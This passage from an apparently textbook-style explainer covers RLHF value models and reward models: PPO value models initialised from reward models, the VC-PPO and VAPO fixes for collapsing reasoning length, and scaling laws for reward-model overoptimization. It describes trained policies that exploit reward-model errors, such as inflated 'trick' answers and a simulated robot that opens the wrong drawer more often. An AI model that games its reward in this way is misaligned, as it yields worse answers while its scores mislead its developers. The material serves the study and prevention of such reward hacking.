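BSPO can't correct errors on supported answers, and the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of those pairs. An answer made entirely of likely tokens can also, as a whole, be unlike anything in the comparisons. Dai and colleagues also note that if the prompt itself is unfamiliar, the reward model may not be able to score any answer to it reliably.

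## Value models started from reward models in language-model training

The errors described so far enter the value model through its training targets. In language-model training, they can also enter earlier, through its starting weights. Since 2020, developers have commonly made the value model by copying the reward model, so the value model's first estimates are whatever scores the reward model happens to produce for unfinished text. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance traced a collapse in training to this practice. The reward model supplied no rewards in that run, so it affected training only through the copied weights.

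### The four networks in the PPO pipeline

The pipeline grew out of work at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward model to people's choices among short pieces of text and used PPO to train a language model against it. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied a revised version to summaries of Reddit posts. Their PPO stage uses four networks:

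- The policy starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of that starting point.
- The reward model, also frozen, scores each finished summary.
- The value model predicts, at every token, the reward still to come.

The policy writes a batch of summaries, and the reward for a summary y of a post x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

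The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β = 0.05 in the main runs. The code applies this penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the token that ends the summary. It then computes advantages with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, and updates the policy and the value model. PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. In a typical setting, once a token's probability has changed by 20% in the direction that the advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the policy update from that batch.

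According to Stiennon and colleagues, the 2019 system used one network as both policy and value model. They separated the two because early updates to the value estimates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pre-training. In a comparison, separate networks reached a higher reward but used more memory. They also started the value model from the reward model's weights, which separation made possible. The comparison was between separate and shared networks, so it doesn't show how much the copied weights helped.

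### Reasons for copying the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the same design for a much wider range of tasks. It trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with a single reward model of 6 billion parameters, and the value model always started as a copy of that reward model. OpenAI had also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could potentially predict people's choices better. It chose the smaller one partly because the larger models' training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a value model, and partly because PPO would have needed far more compute with them.

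Lambert describes starting the value model from a copy of the reward model as a standard that InstructGPT established. The value model can also start from the language model as it was before RLHF, with a new output layer. Less commonly, it starts from a completely re-initialized language model, which takes longer to train. The first implementation detail listed in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) is initializing the value model from the reward model.

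The stated reasons for copying the reward model are brief. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that this gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of the summarization system, says that it can greatly improve the policy's first updates and reduce the policy's drift. The two networks are also similar, since both read text and output a single number for how good it is.

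### What a reward model outputs before the last token

The resemblance does not hold in the middle of an answer. The reproduction study includes the reward model's output at every token of one summary. The outputs are between about −4 and −7 for the opening tokens and rise near the end, to −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end token. With all their policies and reward models, the researchers found that outputs before the end token were almost always negative.

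Only the last of these numbers is a score in the intended sense, because the reward model's loss uses its output at the end token and doesn't directly constrain the others. Developers already avoid using the others as rewards. If an answer reaches the length limit before it ends, the code typically replaces the reward model's output with a fixed penalty, such as −1 in the reproduction or −10 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. But a value model has to make a prediction at every token, so one copied from the reward model starts out using these untrained outputs.

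Both OpenAI papers add a constant to the reward model's output so that human-written answers score 0 on average. This doesn't change the gap between the outputs for finished and unfinished text, because it shifts both by the same amount.

With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, the correct value of a text equals the average correct value one token later. Apart from the effect of the small drift penalty, correct values averaged over many answers therefore stay level from the first token to the last, so a value model whose predictions rise steadily through the average answer must be wrong.

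### How rising values shortened the answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe the consequences for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for US secondary-school students. A verifier checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if not. There was no drift penalty. The value model began as a copy of a reward model, and λ was 0.95.

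Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. A rule that checks only the final answer doesn't obviously favour short reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages. They found that earlier tokens in an answer tended to have higher advantages. They attributed this to the copied value model, which gave lower values to less complete text.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, every answer earns a reward of 1, and the value model's predictions rise evenly from 0 to 1. No token makes any difference to the reward, so every true advantage is 0. But each step raises the predicted value by 0.01, which makes every temporal-difference error 0.01. For a token with n steps left, counting its own, the estimated advantage is

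Â = 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The first token gets an advantage of 0.199, and the token with five steps left gets 0.045. Many PPO programs, including the reproduction of the summarization system, then subtract the batch's average advantage. In this example the average is 0.162, so the first token would have an advantage of +0.037 and the token with five steps left would have −0.117. The last 32 tokens would all have negative advantages, so training would make them less likely even though the answer was correct.

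Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes less, but they don't explain this link in detail. A likely reason is that, as mentioned earlier, values that are too low before the end make stopping look better than continuing.

Suppose a value model predicts −5 for all unfinished text, roughly as in the opening of the summary above. If the policy stops immediately with a wrong answer, the end token's advantage is −1 − (−5) = 4. If it writes another token and reaches a correct answer 50 tokens later, the final jump is 1 − (−5) = 6, but with λ = 0.95 the decision to continue receives only 0.95⁵⁰ × 6, or about 0.46. The advantage for stopping with a wrong answer is therefore almost nine times the advantage for continuing to a correct one. At λ = 1 the advantages would be 4 and 6, so continuing would correctly rank higher.

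### Why ordinary training corrected the values too slowly

The second fault Yuan and colleagues identified is that, at λ = 0.95, the real reward for a finished answer does little to correct the value model's estimates at early tokens. The reward's weight in the value model's training target shrinks with distance from the end of the answer, as it does in the advantage, to about 0.006 at 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000.

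The missing weight goes to the value model's own predictions. If those were right, nothing would be lost. In the example with −5 everywhere, the target 100 tokens before a correct ending is

−5 + 0.006 × 6 ≈ −4.96

although the true reward is 1. The two faults therefore reinforce each other: the copied weights make the early values wrong, and bootstrapping keeps them wrong. At λ = 0.95 a target looks about 20 tokens ahead on average, so with a separate table entry for each position, a correction would need some 400 rounds of training to travel back through an 8,000-token answer. A neural network can generalize from late positions to early ones and may be faster. But the policy is changing all the while, and in these experiments its answers had already collapsed.

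The setting of 0.95 came from simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. Yuan and colleagues point out that a language model usually gets one bounded reward per answer, so a value model needs bootstrapping less to reduce noise.

### Value pretraining and separate settings of λ

Their method, value-calibrated PPO or VC-PPO, makes two changes. The first is value pretraining:

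1. Freeze the policy and let it write answers.
2. Train the value model on the Monte Carlo returns (λ = 1) of those answers.
3. Continue until the value loss and the explained variance show that the predictions have converged, then save the value model as the starting point for PPO.

During pretraining, the value loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the model adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as learning which tokens make success more likely. Pretraining stopped the collapse in length. After 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value model overfitted at 150 steps, but the evidence is thin because the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was practically the same for 100 and 150 steps.

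The other change, called decoupled generalized advantage estimation, is the split described earlier. The value model trains on Monte Carlo targets so that the final reward reaches every token at full weight. The policy uses a λ below 1 to reduce noise in the advantages, which slows its learning.

The paper's summary of the results is a rise in the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. However, the 5.6 comes from runs with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, and the 49.0 from a run with 16,000 (the results table gives 48.8). GRPO, a method without a value model, provides a comparison at both lengths:

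| Method | AIME, 8,000-token limit | AIME, 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | not reported |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |

With the same limit, the two changes raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9. VC-PPO and GRPO were about equal on general science questions and programming problems.

The table has no row for VC-PPO without value pretraining, and the row without separate λ is ambiguous. That row's AIME and science scores are identical to those from another test where both networks used λ = 1. If the two rows are the same run, the drop to 29.4 measures the harm from noisy advantages in the policy, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when the value model learns with λ = 0.95.

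The other test kept the value model at λ = 1 and varied the policy's λ. The AIME score was 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Once the value model was reasonably accurate, the policy learned better with some bootstrapping than with none.

### Setting λ by the length of the answer

A month later, largely the same ByteDance team filled some of these gaps. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined value pretraining and separate λ with five further changes, and tested the removal of each. Their value model still began as a copy of a reward model, but it trained for 50 steps before the policy did. The scores are for the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts:

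| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a looser limit on raising a token's probability | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the policy's loss | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several answers per problem | 55 |

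Removing value pretraining brought back the collapse seen with ordinary PPO, in which the model answered immediately without reasoning. The three largest drops all come from changes to how the method trains or uses the value model. All the drops together total 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and ordinary PPO, so the changes' effects depend on one another and can't be added. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61.

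The length-dependent λ applies only to the policy. A fixed λ of 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead whether the answer has 50 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* makes the distance proportional to the answer's length l:

1/(1 − λ) = αl, which gives λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, the policy's advantages are estimated over a horizon of about 5% of the answer's length. λ is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, the usual 0.95 at 400, 0.98 at 1,000 and 0.998 at 10,000. Compared with a fixed λ of 0.95, the estimates therefore rely more on the value model for answers shorter than 400 tokens and less for longer ones.

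The paper introduces this rule to counter the decay of the final reward, but the reward still has little weight at the start of a long answer unless α is large. Wei and colleagues show that for long answers the weight of the Monte Carlo return at the first token approaches e^(−1/α). With α = 0.05 this is e⁻²⁰, about two parts in a billion. Their own experiments used α from 0.1 to 1.5, and the weight is 14% at α = 0.5 and 51% at α = 1.5.

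The rule changes which predictions the advantage compares. In a 10,000-token answer, a token's advantage depends on the chance of success predicted at each of roughly the next 500 tokens, instead of the next 20. A longer stretch of reasoning is more likely to show whether a step was useful, and the errors of neighbouring predictions can average out more. Nearly all the information about success still comes from the value model, which may be why VAPO fails without value pretraining.

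### Why the copy had seemed to work

The flaw was visible in the token-by-token outputs a year before the ByteDance work. Developers had been starting value models as copies of reward models since 2020, with good results. In the reproduction study, GPT-3.5 judged the best model's summaries better than human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, even though the value model used to train it had started with the same negative values.

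Length probably explains much of the difference, since those summaries had at most 53 tokens. At λ = 0.95 the final reward reaches the first of 53 tokens with a weight of about 7%, and training can soon correct the value model. In the PPO runs of *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which proposes training reward models to score unfinished as well as finished text, a value model copied from an ordinary reward model became accurate after 20 to 30 steps. The drift penalty may also have helped by discouraging the policy from abandoning its usual answer length while the values were still wrong. Yuan and colleagues set this penalty to zero and did not test a run with it, so how much it contributed is unknown.

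Using a verifier doesn't by itself cause the collapse. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open models whose final training stage used PPO with rewards from automatic checks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, starting the value model from a general reward model gave a higher test score than the other starting point tried. It also gave higher average scores across a range of tests. GSM8K problems need much less reasoning than competition mathematics.

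The same paper reports that adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier averages, even though the reward model was a useful starting point for the value model. This may be because training can correct a poor starting point, while an error in the reward remains for the whole run.

### Whether any value function can be plugged in

Yuan and colleagues justify separate settings of λ with a short derivation, and conclude that the advantages can use any value function at all without making the policy's updates more biased. With n tokens left and γ = 1, they write the advantage as

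Â = (1 − λ)[G₁ + λG₂ + … + λⁿ⁻²Gₙ₋₁] + λⁿ⁻¹Gₙ − V(sₜ)

Here Gₖ is the reward over the next k tokens plus the value V(sₜ₊ₖ) of the text at that point, and Gₙ contains only rewards. The derivation then drops the last term, V(sₜ), which is correct because a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token cancels on average. But the value function also appears in G₁ to Gₙ₋₁, where it doesn't cancel and disappears only at λ = 1.

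A small example shows the problem. Suppose every answer earns 0, whatever it contains, and the value model predicts 0.5 for any text that includes the word "wait" and 0 for all other text. Writing "wait" raises the prediction by 0.5, and the prediction falls back to 0 when the answer ends 100 tokens later. At λ = 0.95 the estimated advantage of the word is

0.5 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.497

so the policy learns to write "wait" for no reason. At λ = 1 the two changes cancel and the advantage is 0.

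The paper's own main finding is another counterexample to the claim, which applies to value models copied from reward models. Using such a value model with λ = 0.95 made the policy stop reasoning.

The true value of a text under a given policy doesn't depend on the λ used to learn it, so the value model and the policy can use different settings of λ. If the value model is exact, the policy's gradient is unbiased at any λ. Training the value model on Monte Carlo returns is a sensible way to reduce its errors.

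Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) still make the broader claim in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They write that value estimates act as a baseline and leave the training objective unchanged on average, which they say makes value modelling robust to imperfect models and resistant to reward hacking (earning a high score through flaws in the reward). This is true of advantages computed with λ = 1. With a smaller λ, the policy can learn to exploit the value model's errors much as it exploits a reward model's, at least until new returns correct them. The same researchers used value pretraining and Monte Carlo targets but found that these weren't enough to make the values accurate, so they and others tried further fixes.

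Setting the policy's λ to 1 would remove this bias entirely, but in the ByteDance test it lowered the AIME score from 41.9 to 29.4. With a pretrained value model, the added noise evidently hurt more than removing the bias helped. The untreated copy's bias was large enough to make training fail.

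## Policies that exploit the reward model, and retraining it on their outputs

In the ByteDance experiments, a verifier supplied the rewards, so repairing the value model was enough to make training work. When a reward model supplies the rewards, training can fail even with a perfect value model, because the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimization, where scores rise as answers get worse. Lambert notes that the answers often become long and confident without becoming more helpful.

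### How choosing high scores selects errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. The policy generates n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Like the maximum in Q-learning, this favours answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent, and that both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of about 3.5, half of it quality and half error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind. With both means at 0, it is

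E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

The reward model overestimates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Ordinary noise therefore can't explain why true quality eventually falls.

Rare, large errors can. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always scores 10 and has a true quality of 0, while everything else stays the same:

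| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

Mild selection on the reward model's scores mostly finds good answers, but as selection gets stronger, it increasingly finds answers that score well by exploiting the model's errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the resulting decline in quality to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

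### True reward against distance from the starting policy

Asking people to judge the policy's answers at every stage of training would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained the policy against one of these smaller models while the gold model measured the policy's true reward. Most later studies of overoptimization use the same setup.

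They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

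Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the strength of the later decline. The curves peak at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1), respectively. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help at all. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

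Penalising the policy for drifting from the initial model made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given distance from that model, so the penalty had an effect like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their set-up also treats the gold model's preferences as the truth, so it leaves out the error that arises because people's recorded judgements can differ from what they want.

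The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons and so have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not eliminate the overoptimization.

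### How far a set of comparisons can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true qualities of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

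σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound is again about picking a maximum. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N bell-curve values is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. Picking the best of N answers also takes a KL divergence of about log N. A policy that moves further than about log(pM) has therefore used up what the comparisons can tell it.

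With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the predicted √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though the tests on the larger reward models favoured the predicted form. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but it doesn't cover the later decline, which comes from reward models extrapolating wrongly.

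### What a value model learns from inflated scores

In PPO, the value model learns to predict the reward model's scores, including their errors. Suppose the trick still scores 10 and honest answers score 2. While the policy uses the trick in 10% of its answers, the value of the prompt is 2.8, so the advantage is +7.2 for the trick and −0.8 for an honest answer. When the share reaches 90%, the value is 9.2 and the advantages are +0.8 and −7.2, so PPO strongly discourages the few honest answers that remain.

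The value model correctly predicts the average score throughout, even while the policy exploits the reward model. Its loss can be low and its explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that it predicts) high while the answers get worse. The prediction error is large when the exploit first appears, but a real improvement that raised the score by the same amount would cause the same error.

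The value model doesn't cause this problem, since subtracting the average score of several answers instead of the value model's estimate would give the same advantages. But developers can't use the value model to check the reward model, because its estimates of quality come entirely from the reward model's scores. Correcting those scores requires outside information, such as new human judgements of the policy's current outputs.

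### Four rounds of retraining

Collecting such judgements and retraining the reward model on them closes the loop from the policy back to the reward. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final true reward rises by

βd log k

compared with a single round over the whole distance. They did not test this prediction.

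In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model labeled the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions eight times. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

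Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave much higher gold scores than using only the latest round's comparisons or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than which rounds it came from. Even the two weaker methods avoided the collapse of the first round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

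The choice of reward model mattered less. For reward models with 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the models so far was no better than using the latest one. Averaging their weights into a single network gave similar results.

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but badly overoptimized runs still failed to recover. As in the relearning test on simulated robots, a restarted policy needs a reward model that also scores weak behaviour correctly, which is another reason to keep the early comparisons.

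These results don't refute the prediction of Gao and colleagues, which assumed short rounds that each continue from the last. Wolf and colleagues trained long enough in each round to overoptimize, so a policy that continued from the previous round carried over its overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also explain why the loop may not converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produced leaves it unchanged. The known proof that repeated retraining reaches a stable reward model requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs, which PPO does not guarantee.

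### Reweighting old comparisons towards the current policy

New judgements take time and money to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate.

Their argument starts from the reward model's limited capacity. A network that can't match human judgement everywhere has to compromise, and it fits best where the training data are. These data come from the initial policy π₁, so once the policy has changed to π, the compromise is in the wrong place. Even unlimited comparisons of π₁'s answers would not fix this. What training should minimize is the average loss on pairs written by π, and a standard identity expresses it using the old pairs:

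E_π[loss] = E_π₁[w · loss], where w = π(chosen|x) π(rejected|x) / (π₁(chosen|x) π₁(rejected|x))

The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If the current policy is three times as likely as π₁ to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5.

These weights can become enormous. If both answers in a pair have 50 tokens and each token has become 1.2 times as likely, the pair's weight is about 83 million, and a few such pairs would dominate training. The proven bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio and raise it to a small power, 0.001 in the language-model experiments.

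The full method works in stages:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 of its own answers.
2. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with the new weights.
3. Measure the drift penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one.
4. Reset the value model and continue training.

On summaries of Reddit posts, three stages raised the win rate against the reference summaries for all four language models tested. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three points. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons and judged the results, the summary win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

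It is less clear how much of this comes from the reweighting. An ablation on the summaries, with one run per version, gave these win rates:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset of the value model | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new starting point for the drift penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the drift penalty accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The weights were also very mild, since a power of 0.001 still gives a weight of about 0.99 to a pair that has become a million times less likely. The ablation has no version that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it can't show whether the remaining gain comes from the weights or from retraining. The best evidence for the principle comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model,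 where the weights were applied at full strength. Ordinary PPO stalled there, while three stages came close to the best policy.

In these experiments, retraining the reward model after every 10,000 answers also worked much worse than retraining it after every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value model was the cause, because its loss was high for roughly the first 20,000 answers after each reset. Each correction to the reward can therefore make the advantages unreliable for a while, as happened with simulated robots when stored values lagged behind a new reward.

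### Several reward models at once

An ensemble of five reward models helped in the small gridworld described earlier, but averaging helps less when the models share mistakes. If k models have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, this is still 0.92σ.

Averaging also protects poorly against a large error in one member. Suppose one of five models scores the trick at 10 and the other four score it at 0, while all five score an honest answer at 1.5. The average still favours the trick, by 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score gives the trick 0, and subtracting one standard deviation from the average as an uncertainty penalty gives it −2, so either rule picks the honest answer. But if all five models score the trick at 10, no such rule helps, because the models agree.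 Shared mistakes are likely when the models start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from different rounds of training into ensembles and tested both the average and the lowest of their scores. These ensembles improved the most when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as a single model trained on all the comparisons. But an ensemble has to run every member on every answer, so pooling the comparisons is simpler where it is possible. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ensembles don't directly address the shift from the initial policy's answers to the current policy's. That may be why win rates still slipped in the tests of behavior-supported policy optimization when an ensemble's lowest score was used as the reward.

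### A robot that opened the wrong drawer more often

Developers commonly trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the success rate rises during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case that passes both checks. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images, scored its attempts. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

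The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true success.

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

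The reason that both outcomes grew lies in the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β:

π(attempt) ∝ π₀(attempt) · e^(r(attempt)/β)

Weak optimization against a reward model makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average for all of the initial policy's attempts. Robometer's scores averaged 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Both outcomes therefore became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common. Opening the wrong drawer increased even though it scored slightly lower than success. In a related set-up with stronger optimization, opening the wrong drawer scored highest and the success rate fell, as in ordinary overoptimization.

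This leads to a test that needs no training, which involves running the initial policy, labeling each attempt by its outcome, and checking whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a task with two cubes, where the robot chose a cube by its position, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube failures from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

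The repair removes the part of the score that comes from moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place and renders the images again for Robometer to score. In the flagged arrangement, wrong-cube failures then fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair requires a simulator that can reset objects. The test checks only for failures that someone has thought of in advance, and the repair wouldn't reveal unexpected ones either.

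### Reward errors that help and errors that stall

The initial policy's average score is also the dividing line in a more general analysis by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They study policy gradients for a simplified policy with a single prompt, a finite list of answers and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, each answer has its own parameter, which changes at the rate

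π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average score. An answer with a score below V therefore loses ground, whether its score is slightly or badly wrong. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect either, because π(y) is tiny. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign.

Some reward model errors help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward, V, is then about −0.64. The mediocre answer's parameter grows at a rate of 0.29, about 176 times faster than the best answer's, which grows at 0.0016. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre answer, and it takes a long time to change because the gradient nearly vanishes when one answer has almost all the probability.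 If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time when the best answer starts out rare enough. They assume in the proof that answers share no features. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the mediocre answer may do no harm.

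By the same argument, a bad answer that is common and scores somewhat above average can slow the policy's improvement, even if the best answer scores higher. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on the policy too, so it is hard to judge a reward model on its own. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains with the usual accuracy measure, the share of comparisons ranked correctly. Accuracy usually predicted the gains better when they ignored mistakes in which the rejected answer still scored below the policy's average. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

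Partial credit can stall a policy in the same way when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When each constraint earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the one it already met more often, while rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. Both schemes tended to work when the two constraints were about equally easy at the start. In some other cases partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so choosing safely between them requires knowing what the initial policy can already do.

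## Reward models that already contain a value estimate

In principle, a reward scores what has just happened, and a value predicts the total reward still to come. Learned rewards often mix the two. A person judging an unfinished attempt may score it by how they expect it to turn out, and some reward models are trained directly on estimates of whether a solution will succeed. A value model trained on such scores learns to predict a sum of other predictions. This can be harmless or can ruin training, depending on how those predictions are used in the reward.

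### Clips judged by where they are heading

The usual method for learning rewards from people's preferences between clips assumes that people compare each clip's total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to compare the quality of the decisions. In their example, each step has a reward of −1 and two clips last two steps each. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual method predicts that viewers will choose each equally often. But only one clip shows good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer it.

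Their alternative scores a clip by the sum of its optimal advantages:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The star marks values under the best possible policy, so A* is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Suppose both clips start five steps from a goal, in a state worth −5. The first clip shows two steps towards the goal, which give a total reward of −2 and lead to a state worth −3, so the advantages sum to 0. The second shows two steps away, which also give a total reward of −2 but lead to a state worth −7, so the advantages sum to −4. Given these sums, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that viewers choose the first clip 98% of the time.

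The training code is the same under either assumption. It fits a function whose sum over each clip predicts people's choices. If people judge by advantage, that function approximates the advantage. Developers who mistake it for a reward then pass it to an algorithm that adds it up over time.

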